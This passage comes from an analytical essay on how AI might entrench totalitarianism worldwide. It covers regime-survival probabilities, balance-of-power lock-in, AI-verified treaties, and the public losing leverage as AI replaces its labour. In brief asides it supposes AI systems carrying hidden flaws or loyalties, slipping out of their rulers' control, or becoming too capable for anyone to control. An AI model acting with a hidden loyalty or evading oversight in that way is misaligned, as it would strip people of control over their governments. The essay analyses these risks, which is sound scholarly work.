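of the time. If leaving is as likely as falling, that fraction is one half, and all ten countries are totalitarian at once only (1/2)¹⁰ of the time, or about 0.1 percent. If leaving is ten times less likely than falling, the figure is 39 percent, and if it is a hundred times less likely, 91 percent.

For all ten to be totalitarian at least half the time, falling into totalitarianism must be about fourteen times as likely as leaving it. If the chance of falling is 1 percent per century, totalitarian regimes must last about 140,000 years on average. North Korea's 78 years are almost no evidence about whether any regime could last that long. The argument has to assume permanent regimes, so it can't make them more plausible. It shows that if they are possible, even a small risk of falling into totalitarianism could eventually be enough to make all ten totalitarian.

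Exits may be becoming rarer, because surviving regimes study the ones that fell. In 2006, China's leading state think tank produced an eight-part documentary for party officials on the end of the Soviet Communist Party. As *Saving Socialism* recounts, Xi Jinping told officials in 2012 that an important reason for the collapse was that the party's ideals and beliefs had been shaken. North Korean writers drew the further lesson that hereditary rule had solved the problem of succession. Caplan thought that totalitarian leaders had been careless about who succeeded them, but the Chinese and North Korean parties have plainly tried to be careful. It will take many successions to show whether their precautions work.

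A country's chance of leaving totalitarianism could also depend on how many free countries remain. If Caplan is right about officials who envy life abroad, leaving should become much harder once no free country is left to envy. Suppose each free country has a 1 percent chance per century of becoming totalitarian, and each totalitarian country has the same chance of becoming free, but leaving becomes impossible once the last free country falls. Totalitarianism would then be permanent, even though no single regime was permanent before. A world that begins with ten free countries would take about 1.2 million years on average for all of them to be totalitarian at once, while one that begins with three would take about 33,000 years.

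### When countries' fates are linked

The calculations so far assume that events elsewhere don't affect a country. If all ten countries could only fall together, the chance that they would all fall within 100 centuries would be 63 percent, the same as for a single country, compared with 1 percent if they were independent.

Even a small link between the countries' risks greatly raises the chance that all of them fall. Suppose each country still has a 1 percent chance of falling per century, but a fifth of that risk comes from events that would bring down all ten at once. The chance that all have fallen after 100 centuries rises from 1 percent to about 18 percent. Such an event might be a worldwide catastrophe that persuaded every government to adopt emergency powers, or a hidden flaw or loyalty in AI systems that all ten had bought.

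Links between regimes can also make them fall together. Eastern Europe's Communist governments fell within months of one another in 1989, once it was clear that Moscow would not send troops to save them. North Korean propagandists blamed those governments for copying the Soviet Union too closely, and Kim Jong Il complained in 1992 that they had "acted under the baton of others", accepting reform when Moscow did. This criticism leaves out how often Moscow had forced them to obey, but it is right that regimes that depend on one protector can all fall when that protector changes its policy.

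A totalitarian bloc would therefore have to choose between two risks. If its members relied on one another for weapons, food or AI, each might be safer in an ordinary crisis, but a failure at the centre could free all of them. If they didn't rely on one another, one could leave without the others, and its people might show everyone else that a better life was possible. Orwell's super-states are independent in this sense, so each would have to be extremely stable by itself.

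### Could the balance last?

William MacAskill examines how such a balance might become permanent in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). His argument covers any lasting distribution of power, among free or unfree governments. He thinks AGI could let a single country lock in its institutions even if nobody dominated the world. To have a permanent effect, that country would have to become dominant later or keep a stable share of global power.

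A regime could keep its share under *defence-dominance*, a situation where holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it. In the past this never lasted. Castles and trenches favoured defenders only until attackers found ways to overcome them. MacAskill thinks it could last if it held up to and beyond *technological maturity*, the hypothetical point at which a civilisation has made essentially every discovery it can, because no new weapon could then upset the balance.

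That state is difficult to reach because the world could first enter another absorbing state, in which one conqueror never loses power. If each century brought a 1 percent chance that one state gained a decisive advantage, the balance of power would have a 37 percent chance of surviving 100 centuries and less than a 1 percent chance of surviving 500. So a period long enough for all ten countries to fall one by one would also give one of them plenty of time to conquer the rest.

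Faster progress wouldn't necessarily make the transition safer. If fifty future inventions each had a 2 percent chance of giving somebody a decisive advantage, the balance would have about a 36 percent chance of surviving them all, whether they arrived over a thousand years or over ten. Faster progress would also give rivals less time to respond to each invention, so the risk from each might be higher.

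MacAskill takes the possibility of a permanent balance of power seriously, but he expects one country or a coalition of allies to become far more powerful than everyone else, because faster-than-exponential growth could soon turn even a small lead into a decisive advantage.

Rival regimes might try to prevent this with a treaty enforced by AI. The Forethought essay describes a treaty that each country's own military and police AI obeys, with the other country able to verify this. Two dictators could use such an agreement to guarantee each other's rule, which would be a practical way to reach the permanent peace Orwell mentioned. But both would need a way to read an AI's goals, and the tools for that don't exist yet. A dictator might also refuse to let a rival inspect the AI that kept him in power.

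The regimes could also become secure in stages, as Finnveden and his co-authors suggested, using each period of safety to arrange a longer one. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose, for illustration, that a regime has a 10 percent chance of losing power in the first period, and that this chance halves in each later one. Because the risk shrinks so quickly, the regime would have about an 81 percent chance of never falling. Three such regimes, if independent, would have about a 54 percent chance of all lasting forever, and ten would have about a 13 percent chance. A regime that reduced its risk more slowly, or whose rivals kept inventing new threats, might never reach escape velocity.

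Space settlement could make the balance of power easier to maintain. MacAskill suggests that star systems might be very hard to conquer, in which case whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. He estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies, so settlement could begin surprisingly soon after AI speeds up research. If the powers agreed to divide the stars, a bloc that had never been ahead of the others but held a fifth of the world's power might secure a fifth of the future, much as Althaus feared.

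If the rule were "finders keepers", a modest lead would matter much more. A regime that launched a few years before its rivals might claim most of the nearby stars, even though it could not have conquered any of them on Earth. If star systems proved easy to attack, settlement would only give the rivals more to fight over, and one of them might eventually win everything.

Even then, the timing of the victory would matter. If every contender was already a permanent totalitarian regime, the winner would decide which doctrine people lived under, but people would have lost any realistic prospect of freedom before anyone had a decisive advantage. If some contenders were still free, they might have stayed free for as long as the balance lasted, and the winner's lead would have ended their freedom.

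## Gradual loss of the public's leverage in many countries

The ten-country calculations used a fixed rate at which countries became totalitarian, without a stated cause. A technology that reached all of them at about the same time could be a common cause. It might weaken the public everywhere without a coup, a conquest or anyone planning it.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could slowly lose influence over institutions as AI replaces the human work and consent on which those institutions depended. This could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or a rebellion by AI systems. Each system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost control of their economy and government.

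### What governments need from their people

Governments need people to pay taxes, keep the economy running, fight wars and staff offices. Dorrell writes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* that taxes on employment made up just over 67 percent of government revenue in the United States in 2024, and 46 percent in Britain. Dictatorships also depend on people, at least to guard prisons.

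This dependence has helped people win rights. Governments that wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers had a reason to build schools and extend the vote. European elites also gave up wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, partly because riots and strikes endangered them and stopped their factories. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, takes this explanation from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson and asks what would happen if AI removed the danger.

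Many people supported these reforms because they thought them right, but self-interest also played a part. It meant that even a ruler who cared nothing for the public had to keep much of it healthy, educated and fairly cooperative.

### How a ruler's choice could change

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the public demands free elections and a welfare state. Granting both would cost the ruler and his supporters the equivalent of 10 percent of national output. If he refuses, he must spend 12 percent on police and soldiers, and strikes, emigration and slow work cost him another 12. He concedes, because

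cost of conceding < cost of repression + lost output.

AI could lower both costs on the right-hand side.

| Situation | Repression | Lost output | Total cost of refusing | Cost of conceding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 12 | 12 | 24 | 10 | Concede |
| AI police only | 3 | 12 | 15 | 10 | Concede |
| AI workers only | 12 | 3 | 15 | 10 | Concede |
| AI police and AI workers | 3 | 3 | 6 | 10 | Refuse |

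With these numbers, neither change alone is enough to reverse the ruler's choice, but the two together are. The ruler's country doesn't have to be ahead of any other. If every government got the same AI in the same year, every ruler could move from the first row to the last without any change in the balance of power between countries.

Greater wealth might make rulers more willing to concede. If AI made the economy ten times larger and the costs stayed the same in absolute terms, conceding would cost 1 percent of output and refusing 0.6 percent. Many rulers would pay the extra 0.4 percent to be liked. But such a ruler could give the public money without holding elections, and could stop paying whenever he chose.

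The example is too simple for a democracy, where anyone who wants to withdraw people's rights has to get past courts, opposition parties and voters. The public would lose its leverage there only if those protections also weakened.

### What oil states show

A *rentier state* gets most of its income from a resource such as oil, so it depends less on taxing its citizens or investing in their skills. Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that AI could put every government in this position, because governments would get their revenue from taxing AI companies and would no longer recover the cost of educating their people. They expect the effect to be stronger than with oil, because oil eventually runs out and people have to extract it.

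Oil wealth has had very different results, however. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly over $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. Oman's sultan rapidly expanded public services, and child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea it fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor.

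*Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, cites Oman and Saudi Arabia as oil states where most citizens live in "abject poverty". This claim is hard to reconcile with Oman's record. One reader of *The Intelligence Curse* on the forum LessWrong rejected the standard account of the resource curse altogether. The contrast between Oman and Equatorial Guinea gives some support to such doubts.

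Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats with oil build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine reply that such a ruler can always go back to repression, and that AI surveillance and cheap armed drones could make revolt much less of a threat. Omanis also gained schools and clinics but not the power to remove the sultan, so their health is weak evidence that they had much leverage.

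Norway is a stronger counterexample because it stayed democratic. It had been a stable democracy with a capable civil service for decades before it found oil. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those already fairly democratic did not. AI revenue might therefore do little harm to an established democracy.

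But oil provides only about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue, and Norway still needs its people as workers, soldiers and officials. Norway is an example of what can happen when a government depends somewhat less on its taxpayers. No country has yet stopped needing its people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials all at once.

### How losses in one area could spread

The public might first lose leverage in the economy. Workers receive about 60 percent of American output as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent of output, so people largely decide what the economy produces. Firms that let AI make decisions could take business from slower firms that insisted on human approval. Tax rules also favour software and equipment over workers. Dorrell cites Acemoglu's estimate that taxes raise the cost of labour to American employers by about 25 percent, but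 the cost of software and equipment by only 5 percent.

People could get richer during this change and still lose influence, because AI systems would control a growing share of resources and make more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to meet basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy.

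In the past, a doctrine that ruined its followers tended to disappear when their communities failed. AI systems could write a doctrine, recommend it and repeat it to one another, so it might last with few human believers. That would ease the succession problem Caplan described.

The way a state is governed could change while its constitution stayed the same. Elections might continue, but ministers would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws meant. If the police were also automated, a government could stop a protest before it grew large enough to matter.

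Kulveit and colleagues think that people who use their influence in one area to repair a loss in another could move the problem elsewhere. For example, people might vote for a government that taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. Citizens who used to fund the state would then depend on it for income, which would give the government leverage over them. Meanwhile, AI companies could use their profits to lobby against the tax and persuade the public to oppose it, much as tobacco companies used their money to influence governments and public opinion for decades.

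This explains how one loss could lead to another, but not how strong the effect would be. Pensioners already live largely on state payments and do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. A whole population might keep its influence in the same way. But the human officials and soldiers who uphold pensioners' right to vote expect to grow old themselves. If AI did those jobs, the security of that right would depend on the instructions the AI followed.

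### Why a country might not stop on its own

A government could limit AI to protect its citizens' influence, but this would often slow economic growth. Suppose one country keeps people in charge of its economy and grows by 3 percent a year, while an equally large rival automates everything and grows by 6 percent. After 25 years, the rival's economy would be about twice as large. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limited AI, the most powerful economies might be those where people had the least influence.

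Taxing capital could also be expensive. Dorrell describes an International Monetary Fund study of British households in which a 15 percent tax on capital income restrained inequality but cost households more than twice as much in lost income as it raised in revenue.

States have faced similar pressure before. Drago and Laine draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by MacInnes and colleagues, which argues that states can keep only forms of society that compete successfully with others. Bronze weapons were effective but scarce, which favoured small elites who fought from chariots. Iron was common enough to arm much of the population, so mass armies replaced the charioteers and power became less concentrated. AI could reverse that change if a few people with machines could defeat any number of people without them.

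Caplan saw free rivals as a threat to totalitarian regimes, but in this account competition also gives free countries a reason to stop relying on their own citizens. They could all do so without any one pulling ahead, and Drago and Laine expect several competing powers instead of one dominant one. But if some countries refused to automate and fell far behind, one of the others might gain a decisive advantage.

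### Could the public act in time?

Workers have already won some limits on automation. Hollywood screenwriters went on strike for nearly five months in 2023 and got a contract that stops studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. American dockworkers later demanded a complete ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries. They didn't get the ban, but they secured protection against fully automated equipment.

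Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out this kind of conflict. He objects that they include only feedback that makes the loss worse, and depict a society sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. People also react to what they expect. A rumour that a bank will fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Fear of AI could similarly produce new laws and mass movements before AI had replaced many workers.

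This is a fair criticism of the emphasis in *Gradual Disempowerment*, though Kulveit and colleagues do consider why people might notice the danger and still fail to stop it. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect the public to resist, but these reasons do not show that it would succeed.

The public might not resist AI until its bargaining power is nearly gone. A strike is effective only while employers need the strikers. In simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages can rise for some time and then collapse before automation is complete. Voters who judge AI by their pay might see little reason to resist sooner. *Position* therefore recommends taxing AI early, while governments still have a reason to care about their citizens' support.

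Resistance makes a slow, quiet loss of the public's influence less likely, but it could also end in dictatorship, which would take that influence away faster. German unemployment was just over 30 percent in 1933, the year Hitler took power. Frightened voters might support a leader who promised to protect them from AI companies and then used AI against his opponents.

### Would wider ownership protect people?

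People who could no longer earn wages might still own part of the AI economy. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) warns that democracy could suffer if workers own little capital, and cites Norway as a case where a public fund has probably spread the benefits of resource wealth. The fund holds more than $300,000 for every Norwegian. A 3 percent return would provide about $9,000 per person each year. That would help a good deal but would not replace most people's wages.

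The technology itself might spread, which Carvalho thought became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download. If people could run AGI on their own computers, no company could threaten to cut off a whole country. But the rich would still have little need for other people's work, so Carvalho thinks the danger to democratic institutions would remain even if many AI companies competed.

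Some countries might also own very little of the AI they use. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays licence fees to foreign AI companies. Ownership of its capital gradually moves abroad, where a wealth tax on residents can't reach it, so the government would have to tax the fees before they leave the country. In a country that owns the AI, the main problem is inequality among citizens, and wealth taxes can do more. The simulation assumes that foreign companies hold most of the lasting profit, but its results suggest that sharing ownership within the United States or China would do little for people in other countries.

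Even people with valuable shares would need a government willing to enforce their property rights, and a government that could safely cancel welfare payments might be able to cancel dividends too.

Drago and Laine would rather spread AI tools that keep people productive, so that governments and companies still need them. They also want strong defences against AI-assisted attacks, because they expect that a major catastrophe would lead governments to centralise control of AI. Their plan may not work once AI can do every job better and more cheaply than a person using AI.

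### Would powerless people live under totalitarianism?

People can lose all their leverage without anybody trying to control them. Carvalho imagines a rich family that converts its car factory to make robots, which then grow its food and run its household. Unlike a feudal lord, who needed peasants, this family would need neither workers nor customers. In his worst case, the elite leaves most people to die or even kills them. That would be a catastrophe but not totalitarian rule, because this elite wouldn't want anything from people, including obedience. Other powerless populations might live comfortably, with state payments and AI-generated entertainment.

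Kulveit and colleagues also describe an outcome closer to totalitarianism, in which an AI-run state treats people as threats to manage and they struggle to keep "basic autonomy and dignity". Such a state would have the surveillance and force of a totalitarian one, but it might not impose an ideology because, like a dictator with loyal AI police, it could stay in power whatever people believed.

For the result to be totalitarian, the automated state would have to enforce obedience. A party or religious movement that wanted obedience might gain control of the state more easily once the public could no longer resist. It could also happen by accident. If a government told its AI police to suppress extremist opinions during a wave of terrorism, and nobody could later change the order, the system might go on enforcing an official doctrine that no living person had chosen.

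In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord distinguishes permanent dystopias by who wants them:

- **Enforced.** A small group wants the dystopia and imposes it on everyone else, as the party does in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
- **Undesired.** Nobody wants it, but people can't coordinate to change it.
- **Desired.** Most people want it because they are mistaken about what is good.

Gradual disempowerment would probably begin as an undesired dystopia. It could become an enforced one if a dictator took over the systems that had disempowered people, or a desired one if AI-produced culture taught people to approve of their condition.

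Undesired and enforced dystopias could end in different ways. If competition between states keeps an undesired dystopia going, a state that gained a decisive advantage could end it by removing the competition, though it might then enforce something worse. On this route, a decisive advantage could interrupt lock-in rather than be necessary for it. An enforced dystopia would last as long as its rulers, or the AI systems acting for them, kept both the power to enforce it and the goal of doing so.

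The public could also become permanently powerless without any particular regime becoming permanent. Once people had no work to withhold and no chance in a revolt, they could regain influence only if somebody powerful gave it back. Their rulers might still die, fight one another or lose control of their AI, and any of these events could lead to a totalitarian government being replaced by a merely indifferent one. If Caplan is right that reforms came from insiders, the public's leverage was never the main threat to totalitarian regimes. Losing that leverage would make free countries much easier to turn into dictatorships, but it would do less to make an existing totalitarian regime permanent than replacing human officials with AI would.

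Another LessWrong commenter on *The Intelligence Curse* argued that AI able to automate the whole economy would already be too capable for anyone to control, so no human ruler would be in charge.

Competition also explains powerlessness in many countries better than it explains totalitarianism in all of them. Governments gain an advantage over rivals by automating their factories, offices and armies, but not by forcing powerless people to profess loyalty. A government that spent heavily on this would be at a slight disadvantage against one that left its people alone. For every major state to become totalitarian by this route, rulers or systems pursuing total control would have to prevail in each of them.
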